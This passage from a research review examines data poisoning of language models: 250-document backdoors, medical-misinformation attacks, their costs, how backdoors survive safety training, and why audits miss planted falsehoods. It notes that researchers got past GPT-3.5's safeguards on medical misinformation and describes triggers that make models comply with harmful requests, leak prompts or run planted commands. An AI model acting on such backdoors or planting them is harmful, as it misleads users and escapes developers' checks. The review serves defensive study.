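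Unlike commercial chatbots, these models were small and were all trained on The Pile, which Carew calls a significant limitation. A company that uses other sources might include fewer false pages if it filters them more strictly, or more if it relies mainly on the open web.

The models also lacked instruction tuning and the further training on people's preferences between answers that companies use partly to discourage dangerous advice. Alber and colleagues tried three simpler remedies on their 4-billion-parameter models:

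- They put an instruction to follow medical evidence and avoid harm in front of each opening.
- They searched 23 million PubMed abstracts for the one closest to each opening and gave it to the model to read first.
- They fine-tuned a model with a 0.1 per cent dose on 16,407 pairs of medical questions and answers, going through the set ten times.

None of these remedies significantly reduced harmful text. But the model had never learned to follow instructions, so giving it one was unlikely to help much, and the team acknowledge that the first two remedies might work better on an assistant. The tests were also small. The search used 30 openings and returned only nine different abstracts, so a remedy could have prevented a good part of the harm without producing a statistically significant result. TechSpot therefore overstates the findings when it says the remedies "proved ineffective".

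The second remedy gave reliable documents to a model that had learned falsehoods in training, and its answers did not improve. If larger tests confirm this, limiting a search tool to trustworthy sources would not be enough to make a poisoned model safe.

Zhang and colleagues provide better evidence about later training, because their chatbots kept planted falsehoods after clean fine-tuning. Tian and Rizoiu cite the same work as evidence that some effects also survive preference training. It is therefore reasonable to expect that some planted medical falsehoods would outlast a company's safety training. But the dose in Zhang and colleagues' work was a hundred times the lowest dose in the medical study, and none of these studies has shown that falsehoods planted at 0.001 per cent would persist.

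Reviewers of medical AI have nevertheless applied the finding to hospitals. Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, repeat the 4.8 per cent figure when describing technical weaknesses. Goh and colleagues cite the study as proof that the clinical stakes "are not theoretical". The study does show that false text in pretraining data can make a model's medical statements worse, but the stakes for the systems that hospitals now use are still inferred.

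A 2026 study described in Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* did test such systems, but it put the false claims in the prompts rather than the training data. Researchers gave nine leading models more than a million prompts, some of which contained a false medical claim inside a realistic hospital note or social media discussion. The models sometimes repeated the claim as if it were true, which shows that commercial safety training does not reliably stop a model from passing on a medical falsehood. The study does not show how a model treats falsehoods from its own training data.

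### The price of an attack

Tangermann quotes the team's estimate that the 2,000 vaccine articles, about 1,500 pages, cost five dollars to generate. This fits the less than 100 dollars they paid for each set of 50,000 articles, or about a fifth of a cent per article. They produced 150,000 articles within 24 hours. GPT-3.5 had safeguards against writing medical misinformation, but the team got past them easily.

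They also estimated the cost of attacking Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter model that Meta trained on 2 trillion tokens. To poison the same share of its training text, an attacker would need 40,000 articles, costing under 100 dollars. By the same method, poisoning the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, pretrained on 5.93 trillion tokens, would take about 100,000 articles of 600 tokens each and cost around 200 dollars.

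These sums cover only the writing, and the five-dollar figure suggests that its cost is no longer an obstacle. Before the developer collects the data, an attacker would also have to publish the articles on sites that a crawler visits. The articles would then have to get through filters for quality, spam and duplicates, and if only one in ten did, the attacker would need ten times as many. Such filters might easily catch forty thousand pages of similar prose on a few new websites, while spreading the pages over established sites would take far more work than generating them.

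The estimate for Llama 2 also assumes that an attacker must poison the same share of the text as the corpus grows. If an attack instead needs a fixed number of documents, the original 2,000 articles might be enough for the larger model too.

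## The 250-document experiment on models of different sizes

How hard it is to attack a large model depends on whether the attacker must poison a fixed share of its training text or only a fixed number of documents. Earlier researchers had assumed it was a fixed share. In October 2025, Souly and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Oxford tested that assumption by training 72 models from scratch. They found that 250 poisoned documents planted the same backdoor in models of 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the larger models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

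The backdoor made a model output gibberish whenever a chosen keyword appeared. In its summary of the work, Anthropic explains that gibberish is easy to measure and that researchers can test for it right after pretraining. Many other backdoors, such as one that inserts faulty code, can be measured reliably only after fine-tuning.

### How the team varied the poison and the clean text

Larger models need more text to train well. Souly and colleagues followed a common rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter, so they trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on 12, 40, 140 and 260 billion tokens respectively. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double those amounts, which changed the quantity of clean text without changing the model. For each of the eight resulting combinations of model and corpus, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned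 documents at random through the training text, and they trained every version three times with different random settings.

A poisoned document consisted of a passage of ordinary text, the keyword, and then several hundred random tokens. To test a model, the team took 300 ordinary excerpts, let the model continue each one with and without the keyword, and compared the perplexity of the two sets of continuations. For a continuation of n tokens,

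perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log P(token | preceding text))

A perplexity of 50 means the average token is as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens. The team counted the attack as successful if the keyword raised perplexity by more than 50, because at that point the text had visibly broken down.

### Results for each dose

The backdoor formed in models of every size with 250 or 500 poisoned documents, but 100 did not reliably produce it in any model. The table gives approximate values from Anthropic's descriptions of its charts, for models trained on the usual amount of text. The second column is calculated from the point in training when perplexity began to rise.

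| Model (parameters) | Poisoned documents seen before the effect began (250-document runs) | Final rise in perplexity, 250 documents | Final rise in perplexity, 500 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 190 | 240 | 355–460 |
| 2 billion | 110 | 410–520 | 355–460 |
| 7 billion | 140–150 | 400–500 | 355–460 |
| 13 billion | 140–150 | 400–500 | 355–460 |

The exact heights mean little. They are roughly 200 to 320 in another chart of the 2-billion-parameter runs, and all of these values are far above 50.

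With 250 documents, the smallest model learned the backdoor last and showed the weakest effect, so the number of documents needed was only roughly the same across model sizes. With 500 documents, the differences between sizes largely disappeared. The effect began after about 110 to 190 documents, which suggests that the runs with 100 fell only a little short. The lowest number that worked was 250, but the team did not test any number between 100 and 250, so the true minimum may be lower.

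### A fixed count and a fixed share

The 420,000 tokens in the 250 documents made up a very different share of each corpus:

| Model (parameters) | Training text (tokens) | Share taken up by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million, half the usual text | 6 billion | 0.007% |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

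(Working backwards from the rounded share in the last row gives 416,000 tokens.)

The poisoned share of the training data in the first row is 43 times the share in the last, yet the backdoor formed in both cases. If an attacker had to poison 0.007 per cent of every corpus, the 13-billion-parameter model would require 18.2 million tokens, or about 10,800 documents of the same average length, and the Olmo 3 corpus would require nearly 250,000 documents. If the number needed stays fixed even at that scale, 250 documents would be enough for both.

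When the number of poisoned documents needed for an attack is fixed, a larger training corpus no longer protects a large model. A larger corpus also draws on more websites where someone could plant text. Souly and colleagues therefore conclude that attacks become easier as models grow.

Anthropic is more cautious in its summary about how much this helps an attacker. It argues that the main obstacle was getting any page into the training data, and that an attacker who could guarantee one page could make it longer. But the team did not test a single long page, and some of their other results suggest that concentrated poison works less well than the same amount spread out.

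### Why more clean text did not weaken the backdoor

Souly and colleagues suggest that two effects offset each other. A larger model trains on more clean text, which might dilute the poison, but it also learns more from each example.

Adding clean text appears to have diluted the effect of the poisoned documents very little. The backdoor appeared in the 600-million-parameter model after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents, whether the corpus had the usual 12 billion tokens, half that or double. A simple explanation is that the keyword almost never occurs in clean text, so adding more clean text does little to weaken its link with gibberish.

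Clean examples can even help a backdoor to form. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on small sets of poisoned examples that did not create a backdoor on their own. When mixed with clean examples of the same task and format, the same poisoned examples reliably created one. Without clean examples, nothing in the training data shows whether the planted behaviour belongs to the trigger or to the task as a whole.

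To test the count rule on a second behaviour, Souly and colleagues resumed the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers published copies from many stages of training. Here the trigger switched the output from English to German. The team varied the poisoned share from 0.1 to 5 per cent, and success again followed the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. They also poisoned copies from about a quarter of the way through the original training, halfway through and almost at the end. In each case, four batches made up entirely of poison were enough. (A batch is the group of examples that a model processes before each change to its weights.)

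Four batches contained about 4,100 examples, far more than 250. The team found that a model needed more poisoned examples when more of them were in the same batch. They suspect that whether the poisoning works depends partly on how many separate weight changes involve poisoned examples. When poisoned documents are scattered across a long training run, nearly all of them land in different batches, so 250 documents could produce almost 250 such changes. This would help explain why so few were enough in the main experiment.

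### The same pattern in fine-tuning

The team then fine-tuned Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. When they increased the training set from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the number of poisoned examples needed hardly changed.

They repeated the test with GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. For the switch to German, success passed 80 per cent with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples in training sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. That is 5 to 9 per cent of the smallest set but less than 0.1 per cent of the largest. A formula fitted to these runs, with b poisoned examples in a set of n, was

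success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^b)

Solving the formula for a success rate of 80 per cent gives 32 poisoned examples when n is 1,000 and 37 when n is 100,000. Both are below the 50 to 90 reported for the actual runs, and the team warn that slightly different data could have produced a different formula. Its shape is still informative, since an attacker needs only about five more examples when the set is a hundred times larger.

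The number of poisoned examples needed depended on the training settings. For GPT-3.5, it fell from 90 to 20 when the team raised the learning rate, which controls how far each batch moves the weights, from its lowest to its highest setting. A count from one experiment is therefore a poor estimate for a developer who uses different settings.

Poisoning during fine-tuning also had little visible effect on general test scores. One poisoned Llama model answered 75 of 100 easy school science questions correctly, compared with 95 for the original model. But a model fine-tuned without poison scored only 50, so the drop came from the fine-tuning itself, perhaps because the clean data was less varied.

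More complicated behaviours seem to need more poisoned examples. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained models to take a concealed harmful action, and also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the training data. But across 161 runs, no model learned this behaviour from fewer than 750 poisoned examples.

### What further clean training removes

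Developers keep training a model after any given poisoned page, so a backdoor reaches users only if it survives the later training. Souly and colleagues trained the poisoned Pythia models for at least 1,700 further steps on clean text. Almost every triggered test succeeded at the start, but the backdoor then faded slowly, at a speed that varied with how the team had mixed the poison into the data. Because they compared only three mixtures, the team do not claim to know why the speeds differed.

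Clean training also made some of the backdoors more precise. Just after poisoning, Pythia sometimes switched language in response to phrases that only resembled the trigger. This stopped quickly during clean training, but the response to the real trigger faded more slowly. Clean training could therefore make the backdoor temporarily harder to find by accident.

Fine-tuning on clean data had a stronger effect. When Llama's poisoned examples all came at the beginning, the attack's success rate fell almost to zero after 100,000 clean examples. The team also fine-tuned the language-switching models on German questions with English answers. For GPT-3.5, 100 of these examples cut the success rate to below 30 per cent, and for Pythia, 2,000 cut it almost to zero.

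This remedy had an advantage because its examples trained the model to do the opposite of the planted behaviour. A developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted can't target the training so precisely. Safety training discourages harmful answers in general, but it may include nothing that discourages gibberish after a particular keyword.

Souly and colleagues did not put the models with the gibberish backdoor through the later training that turns a model into a chatbot, and they state that they did not assess whether the backdoor survives it. Hu and colleagues nevertheless cite the study as evidence that such backdoors do survive this training.

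### Which behaviours survived in Zhang and colleagues' chatbots

Zhang and colleagues did follow planted behaviours into finished chatbots. They pretrained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, and fine-tuned them on helpful and harmless answers. Then came preference training, which uses pairs of answers to make the better one more probable. The falsehoods and product preferences described earlier were one of four kinds of planted behaviour. The other three needed a trigger:

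| Planted behaviour | Trigger | Effect after all later training, at a dose of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Output gibberish | yes | up to 100% of triggered answers |
| Repeat the confidential text in the prompt | yes | models above 1 billion parameters leaked more than clean models under a hand-written attack |
| Comply with harmful requests | yes | no consistent rise in unsafe answers |
| Favour a false fact or a chosen product | no | a consistent shift towards the planted answer |

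The backdoor for harmful requests was the only one that later safety training directly opposed, which may be why it failed. The trigger still affected those models, which often responded with incoherent text. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models, trained on about 5 per cent of the text used for the full Olmo model, may have been too weak to learn such a complicated pattern. Souly and colleagues point to an earlier experiment in which backdoors were more likely to survive safety training in larger models, although those researchers planted the backdoors through fine-tuning.

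Zhang and colleagues tested smaller doses only for gibberish. The backdoor clearly survived at 0.001 per cent of the training text but not at 0.0001 per cent. They trained every model on 100 billion tokens, so these shares correspond to 1 million and 100,000 tokens. In the later study, 420,000 tokens were enough and 168,000 (100 documents) were not, so the minimum for gibberish is in a similar range in both studies. Zhang and colleagues could not have discovered the count rule because their corpus was always the same size, so a given share was always the same number of tokens.

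### A harder behaviour in 2026

Anthropic left open whether the pattern would hold for models above 13 billion parameters or for more complex behaviours. Hu and colleagues examined the second question in October 2026. Their backdoor was meant to survive all the later training that turns a model into an assistant that operates a computer, and then to make that assistant run a planted command.

The attack never succeeded in their five runs with 250 documents, which used models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. But their documents were only about 200 tokens each, so 250 of them contained an eighth as much text as in the gibberish experiment. Their runs with 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens, are a fairer comparison. In those, the planted command appeared for at most 1.4 per cent of requests, even when each request was tried 32 times.

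The attack became strong only with far more poisoned documents. When they made up 0.1 per cent of a 100-billion-token corpus, or about 500,000 documents, the file-path trigger succeeded 13.1, 51.9 and 92.7 per cent of the time, in order of increasing model size. The wording of the documents mattered as much as their number. Writing the same number of documents differently lowered the attack's success rate on the largest model from 92.7 to 3.2 per cent.

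These experiments show that 250 documents is not a universal threshold, but they don't settle whether the count rule holds for the harder behaviour. With 50,000 documents and the rare-string trigger, the success rate was 20.8 per cent for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and only 0.8 per cent for the 4-billion-parameter model, which was trained on more clean text. If the count rule held, the rates should be similar, but each comes from a single run. Chance had a large effect elsewhere in the study. With the file-path trigger at the 0.1 per cent dose, success rates for three otherwise identical 1.7-billion-parameter models ranged from 24.4 to 83.5 per cent.

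### Why 250 documents is not a figure for medical falsehoods

Gibberish after a rare keyword is about the easiest behavior to plant, because the model only has to learn that normal text stops at the keyword, and nothing else in the corpus contradicts this. Zhang and colleagues note that filters for improbable text might catch gibberish before it reaches the model. Souly and colleagues put their documents directly into the training data, so the documents did not have to pass such a filter.

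A false medical claim without a trigger has to compete with true statements on the same subject, and more clean text usually brings more of them. The balance between true and false text therefore probably matters, as it did in Churina and colleagues' experiments. The share of poison also matters for a model's general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, compared poisoned models with matching clean ones and found that the damage to ordinary text roughly followed

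relative rise in perplexity = C × (poisoned share)^a

where C and a changed with the size of the model and the length of training. They used larger doses than backdoor studies do and did not test a trigger, so their result doesn't conflict with the count rule.

Studies that planted falsehoods have also used more text than the gibberish experiment did. Zhang and colleagues used 100 million poisoned tokens for 50 factual and 50 product comparisons. Divided evenly, that is 1 million tokens per comparison if one model had to learn both sets, or 2 million if it learned only one. Either amount is at least twice the text in all 250 gibberish documents. The smallest dose in the New York University study of vaccine misinformation was also about a million tokens. Neither study looked for the minimum needed to plant a single claim.

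Later training may weaken such claims more in larger models. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports an experiment with planted preferences that needed no trigger. At a dose of 0.1 per cent, a model with 65 million parameters chose the favoured option 18.6 percentage points more often than a clean model after pretraining, and 7.4 points more often after instruction tuning. It thus kept about 40 per cent of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15 per cent. These models are all small, but the trend is the opposite of the one Hu and colleagues found for their backdoor.

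An attacker could instead tie a false medical claim to a rare trigger phrase, so that the claim wouldn't compete with true statements. The count rule might then apply, but the number of documents needed in pretraining is unknown. In Xia and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment, 100 poisoned dialogues seldom made the counselling chatbots name the planted drug, but 500 usually did. Souly and colleagues planted no medical claims, so their experiment is not evidence that 250 documents could make a model give false medical advice.

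## Whether a planted falsehood changes decisions as well as answers

Most poisoning experiments measure what a model outputs when someone asks about the planted subject or uses the trigger. People and programs also use a model's answers to make decisions. A program may compare a reported number with a limit, or an official may act on a briefing. In October 2026, Tian and Rizoiu, of the University of Technology Sydney, tested whether a planted falsehood affects such decisions, without using trigger phrases. They first trained models on false capital cities and used the models' answers in a guessing game. They then trained a model on real Facebook posts about Australia's bushfires.

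### The capital-guessing game

In the game, a fixed rule picks a country's capital from eight city cards, using only a model's answers to seven yes-or-no questions. Each question names four of the cities and asks whether the capital is among them. The model is not shown the full board or told that its answers lead to a choice, and its training text does not mention the game.

Suppose the country is France and the planted capital is Berlin. The table shows one possible board. Each row gives the answers that would be correct if its city were the capital.

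| Card | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Q6 | Q7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Berlin | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Lima | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Rome | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Madrid | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Oslo | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Cairo | no | no | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
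| Tokyo | no | no | no | no | no | no | no |

Any two rows differ in exactly four places, and the rule picks the row closest to the model's answers, so a single wrong answer never changes the choice. For example, if the model gets only question 3 wrong, its answers differ from the Paris row in one place and from every other row in at least three, so the rule still picks Paris.

The Paris and Berlin rows differ only on questions 2 to 5. If three of those four answers fit Berlin, the rule picks Berlin. If only the answers to questions 3 and 4 fit Berlin, then Paris, Berlin and Lima are equally close, and the rule breaks the tie by how strongly the model favoured each answer. A further mistake on question 1 would make Lima the closest row, even though no training text called Lima the capital of France.

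The model doesn't write its answers. For each group of four cities, the test program calculates

lean towards yes = log P("true" | question) − log P("false" | question)

It then does the same for the other four cities and records a yes if the first group's value is higher. This cancels out any general bias the model has towards the word "true".

### A control trained on true statements

As in their exam experiment, Tian and Rizoiu paired each poisoned model with a control trained on the same text in the same order, except that the control's added statements named the true capital.

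For the two smallest models, the text contained 19,995 true background statements, including 465 about each of 11 target countries. It also contained another 1,000 statements about each target country, which were false for the poisoned model and true for the control. The poisoned text still included the right answers, but the false ones outnumbered them about two to one.

Extra training on true text can ruin a model's decisions as well as lower its exam scores. In a smaller experiment, a Llama model trained on true statements answered every direct question correctly. When asked to choose by writing A or B, it instead repeated a passage from its training text in all 768 tests.

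Two clean models also disagree on some boards by chance. To measure this, the researchers trained a second control with different random settings for the two smallest models, and calculated

excess change = boards that change between control and poisoned model − average number that change between the two controls

where both terms count the same kind of change, such as from the true card to the false one, as a share of all boards.

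### Direct answers and game choices

The direct check used five sentence openings for each country and compared the probabilities the model assigned to the true and false capitals as continuations. The table gives the percentage of checks in which the poisoned model assigned the false capital the higher probability, then the percentages of boards on which the rule picked the false card and the true card.

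| Model (parameters) | False capital in direct checks | False card, control / poisoned | True card, control / poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (0.5B) | 100.0 | 6.9 / 21.3 | 56.5 / 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5B) | 100.0 | 1.6 / 5.6 | 88.7 / 85.1 |
| Qwen2.5 (3B) | 97.2 | 1.8 / 4.9 | 91.4 / 87.6 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 96.4 | 2.4 / 6.8 | 84.7 / 79.2 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 99.4 | 1.1 / 2.8 | 95.8 / 88.4 |
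| Gemma 2 (9B) | 98.6 | 3.1 / 13.4 | 88.1 / 61.7 |
| Qwen3.5 (9B) | 99.6 | 0.3 / 2.7 | 99.4 / 96.1 |
| Kimi Linear (48B) | 95.8 | 2.6 / 6.4 | 84.2 / 78.9 |

In the direct checks, the models favoured the false capital 95.8 to 100 per cent of the time, but the false card came up only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with the controls. Tian and Rizoiu call the difference between these two results an audit gap. Direct questions alone can show that a model has absorbed a falsehood, but not how often its decisions will be wrong.

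The dose also affected the two measures differently. When the researchers raised it from 500 to 1,000 false statements per country, the smallest model's rate in direct checks rose from 54.5 to 100 per cent, but its rate of false cards rose only from 17.7 to 21.3 per cent.

The researchers traced where the effect weakened in the smallest model. The model favoured the false capital 94.5 per cent of the time when they offered all eight cities as possible answers. When they asked a single question that put the true and false capitals in different groups, its answer fitted the false capital on 42.4 per cent of boards, compared with 26.9 to 28.6 per cent for clean models. Most of the drop therefore came from changing the type of question, before the rule had corrected anything.

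A likely reason is that the direct checks resemble the training sentences, while questions about groups of cities do not. Those questions may depend more on what the model learned before the poisoning. If so, the size of the gap is partly due to the design of this game. A travel-booking program that asked the model for the capital of France and used the reply directly could go wrong almost every time.

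### Errors beyond the planted answer

The rule picked the true card 3.3 to 26.4 points less often with the poisoned models than with the controls. In seven of the eight models, this drop was larger than the rise in picks of the false card, so some of the new errors involved the other six cities. Gemma 2 had the largest drop, 26.4 points, but its picks of the planted capital rose by only 10.3 points.

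Some of these errors arise in the same way as the choice of Lima in the example. In the smallest model, accuracy fell from 68.7 to 54.7 per cent on questions that separate the true and false capitals, but rose from 73.1 to 76.2 per cent on questions that put both in the same group. The falsehood still affected the answers, even when the rule led to a card that seems unrelated.

In a separate run with 128 false statements per country, Gemma's accuracy fell by 13 points on the first kind of question and 19 on the second. The correct answer to the second kind doesn't depend on which of the two cities is treated as the capital, so the training seems to have weakened Gemma's ability to answer group questions in general.

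Errors can also spread to neighbouring topics. In *Swallowing the Poison Pills*, Peng, Wu and Chen (2025) fine-tuned models on texts that were accurate except for one changed detail, such as a date, a place or a name. With 200 poisoned samples about well-known subjects like the chipmaker Nvidia, the error rate rose by about 42 percentage points on the changed details and by about 15 on related companies such as AMD. Poisoning obscure subjects affected related topics much less. The researchers suggest that models store well-known subjects with many links between them, and that errors can spread through those links.

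Obscure subjects were easier to corrupt than well-known ones. In Peng and colleagues' main test, on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, 200 samples raised the error rate by 53.6 points for obscure subjects and 34.9 points for well-known ones. This fits the expectation that a model picks up a falsehood more easily when it has learned few true statements about the subject. But they measured only factual answers, and they describe the effect on later reasoning as an open question.

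### Facts that pass a direct check

A model can also answer the direct question correctly and still contribute to a wrong decision. With 500 false statements per country, the two smallest models still favoured the true capital in 15 of 33 cases (11 countries in each of three training runs). These 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which the 0.5-billion-parameter model's choice changed from the true to the false card, and for 12 of 18 such boards in the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Between the two clean models, only about 3 and 1.5 boards changed this way.

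The explanation is the size of the model's preference, which a pass or fail does not show. In the smaller model, for the facts that passed, the difference between the log probabilities of the true and false capitals fell from an average of 18.4 per token to 0.15. Per token, the true capital went from about 100 million times as likely as the false one to about 1.2 times as likely. For the facts that failed, the difference fell from 16.4 to −0.30. Both groups moved almost equally far and happened to stop on opposite sides of zero. With differences this small, asking the question in another form can easily change which capital the model favors.

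After Tian and Rizoiu subtracted the changes that occur between clean models, facts that passed the check still led to new false choices on 6.1 per cent of boards in the smaller model, compared with 6.6 per cent for facts that failed. In the larger model, the rates were 2.8 per cent for facts that passed and 0.9 per cent for facts that failed. These differences could be due to chance, so passing the check gave no clear assurance that the decision was unaffected.

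A model's written answer can also differ from the answer it scores highest. In tests with one model each from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, some written answers gave the false capital even though the true one had scored higher. The reverse never happened. A check that only compares scores can therefore miss falsehoods that users would see.

Asking a model for an intermediate step can also make a planted falsehood affect its answer. A poisoned 1.5-billion-parameter model correctly named the Chilean peso when asked only for the currency used in Chile's capital. When told to name the capital first, it answered Berlin and then the euro. Across 231 such questions to three poisoned models, the answer matched the planted city in 63 cases when the model had to name the capital first, and in one case when it did not. Only four of these prompts, all from one model, passed strict checks that the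 model knew the underlying facts, so the example shows that this can happen but not how common it is.

Churina and colleagues looked for the layer at which their models began to favour the false answer over the true one. After each layer, they converted the model's internal signal into a provisional preference between the two answers. In a 3-billion-parameter model with 36 layers, the shift towards the false answer was concentrated in about the last ten. For a question about the fastest land animal, the model favoured the correct answer until layer 26, when the preference changed abruptly. Replacing the signal in a late layer with the one from an unpoisoned model restored the correct preference in up to 56.8 per cent of cases, though this was harder where the false preference was strong.

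If much of the original knowledge survives in earlier layers, a model might still use it when a question is worded differently, which would help explain the gap in the capital game. But the path through the middle layers varied greatly from question to question, and nobody has run this analysis on the capital-game models. The effect of poisoning also differed in Russian. Churina and colleagues' models gave fewer correct answers there too, but their wrong answers were more often unclear and less often the planted falsehood.

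### What broad tests detect

General exams are even worse than direct questions at detecting poisoning, as the medical exams in the New York University study had suggested. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models of 8 and 70 billion parameters with up to 250 poisoned samples, then tested them on five standard benchmarks. No benchmark score fell by more than 1.6 points, but errors on the poisoned subjects rose by more than 23 points in the smaller model and 17 in the larger.

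One of Tian and Rizoiu's experiments shows how a general exam can fail to detect a planted falsehood. They trained a model to place the spleen on the wrong side of the body, and it favoured the false description in all 12 direct checks. Only six of the exam's 14,042 questions mention the spleen, and only two of those ask where it is. The poisoned model answered both location questions correctly.

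Results can also change with the format of the exam. Without worked examples, the model trained on false capitals scored almost the same as its control. With five worked examples before each question, it scored 1.16 points lower than the control, more than chance would explain. A comparison with only the original model, which had no added training, would have missed this difference, because in that format the poisoned model scored 72.08 per cent and the original 72.07.

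A study that lacks a control, or ignores the one it has, can also overstate the harm done by false training data. Churina and colleagues conclude that false statements damage common-sense reasoning, because their poisoned 3-billion-parameter models fell from 0.529 to between 0.367 and 0.408 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text. But their control, a model of the same size trained on unpoisoned text, lost 0.15 to 0.17, as much as the poisoned ones, so the narrow training itself probably caused most of the drop. Their 7-billion-parameter models lost more, but they report no unpoisoned control of that size.

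### What truthful retraining repaired

The obvious remedy for a planted falsehood is to train the model on the truth. Tian and Rizoiu compared this with the same amount of further training on true statements about other countries.

After training on the unrelated statements, the models began their answer with the false city on 146 of 165 prompts, up from 121. Backdoors in Pythia, by contrast, had slowly faded under clean training.

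Training on the true capitals repaired the direct answers. In one experiment with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, false statements had replaced all the true ones in the poisoned text. After retraining, the models favoured the true capital in 96.4 to 100 per cent of direct checks, but the rule picked the true card only 10.8 per cent of the time, slightly less than the 12.5 per cent expected by chance. With clean models retrained the same way, it picked the true card 88.4 per cent of the time.

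To separate the effect of the earlier poisoning from that of retraining in general, the researchers calculated

effect of earlier poisoning = (C − U for the poisoned model) − (C − U for the clean model)

where C is game accuracy after retraining on the correct capitals and U is accuracy after training on unrelated statements. The result was −67.3, −27.3 and −72.4 points in the three runs.

Tian and Rizoiu conclude that correction restored the fact but not the decisions built on it. That is slightly misleading, because the poisoned models had mostly made the right decisions before the corrective retraining, scoring 81.1 to 93.5 per cent in the game. The retraining itself made their decisions worse. It did not bring back the planted capital, since the rule picked the false card on only 25 of 825 boards. For unknown reasons, the models' yes-or-no answers had instead become close to random, even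 on questions where the falsehood made no difference.

This result also comes from the less realistic version of the attack, because nobody can remove every true statement about a country from the web. When the false statements appeared alongside the true ones, retraining raised the preference for the true capital to 98.8 per cent, and game accuracy fell from 88.8 to 82.7 per cent. The direction of the gap between poisoned and clean models varied from run to run. On this evidence, truthful retraining repairs most of the damage when the original poisoned text also contained the true statements.

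Some traces of the falsehood remained after retraining. When a prompt told the models to treat the false capital as correct, the rule picked it on 125 of 165 boards for the retrained poisoned models and 72 of 165 for the retrained clean ones. The true capital's lead was also much smaller in the poisoned models, though checking only which capital scored higher would not reveal this.

### The Australian bushfire posts

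During the 2019–20 fires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson, and some gave the figure as 183. In the police update of 6 January 2020, 183 was the number of people who had faced legal action over bushfire-related offences, including those who received only a caution. Police had charged 24 people over fires they allegedly lit deliberately.

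Tian and Rizoiu trained copies of a small Qwen model on 256,000 tokens of text, with three runs for each of three conditions. (They call the model Qwen3.5 in the main text but Qwen2.5, with 1.5 billion parameters, in the appendix and the table of experiments.) One condition included 100 passages from the false posts, which made up 1.76 per cent of the tokens. Another had corrected versions of the same passages, and the third had neutral text in their place. All three also included a true statement of what the 183 cases were, so that the models could not learn the false story from the number alone.

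The researchers then gave each model 12 requests for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires. Ten of the requests did not mention arson, and none contained the false claim. Two people labelled the answers without knowing which model had written them, and they agreed on every arrest claim.

| Training text | Answers claiming arson arrests | Answers with a wrong number of people charged |
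|---|---|---|
| False posts | 15 of 36 | 17 of 36 |
| Corrected posts | 3 of 36 | 18 of 36 |
| Neutral text | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |

Requests for a public briefing had the worst results. Models trained on the false posts included the false claim in seven of nine answers, and the other models never included it. Models trained on the corrected posts often described the charges correctly but still got the number wrong, reporting 14 people instead of 24. The neutral models made few such mistakes. Judging from the sample answers, this was because they tended to write about the fires and leave out the charges.

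Only seven of the 15 false answers gave 183 as the number of people police had arrested. The other eight gave 13, 18 or 133. A fact-checking program that searched for the false number 183 would therefore have missed more than half of the false answers.

### Which part of the posts taught the claim

The posts gave a wrong number and misdescribed what the police had done. In a further experiment, Tian and Rizoiu varied these two errors separately. Each row of the table covers 12 answers from three training runs.

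| Number in the passages | Wording in the passages | Answers claiming arson arrests | Answers giving 183 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | charges over alleged deliberate fires | 0% | 0% |
| 24 | arrests for arson | 58.3% | 0% |
| 183 | charges over alleged deliberate fires | 0% | 41.7% |
| 183 | arrests for arson | 66.7% | 41.7% |

Models learned the arson story from the wording about arrests, with or without the inflated number. Models trained on that wording never gave the correct description, that people had been charged, while models trained on the wording about charges gave it in at least half of their answers. A second set of questions showed the same pattern. Models trained on the arrest wording claimed arrests in 14 to 16 of 36 answers, and models trained on the charge wording did so in none.

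This is awkward for fact-checkers, because a number is easy to search for and compare with a source, but catching a changed description, such as "arrested" for "charged", requires knowing the difference. Half of the false passages in this experiment had the correct number beside the changed description.

### When the number fades but the decision stays wrong

The team also asked the models trained on the Facebook posts how many people police had charged over deliberately lit fires, and compared each reply with thresholds of 50 and 100. Both thresholds lie between the true figure, 24, and the false one, 183.

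A quarter of the way through training, the models exposed to the false posts gave the planted figure, 183, in 22 of 48 replies. By the end, only 3 replies gave it, but wrong decisions had risen from 78 to 86 out of 96. Of the 22 replies that had given 183, 15 changed to 133, which is also above both limits, so those decisions stayed wrong. An auditor who looked only for 183 could have mistaken its decline for an improvement.

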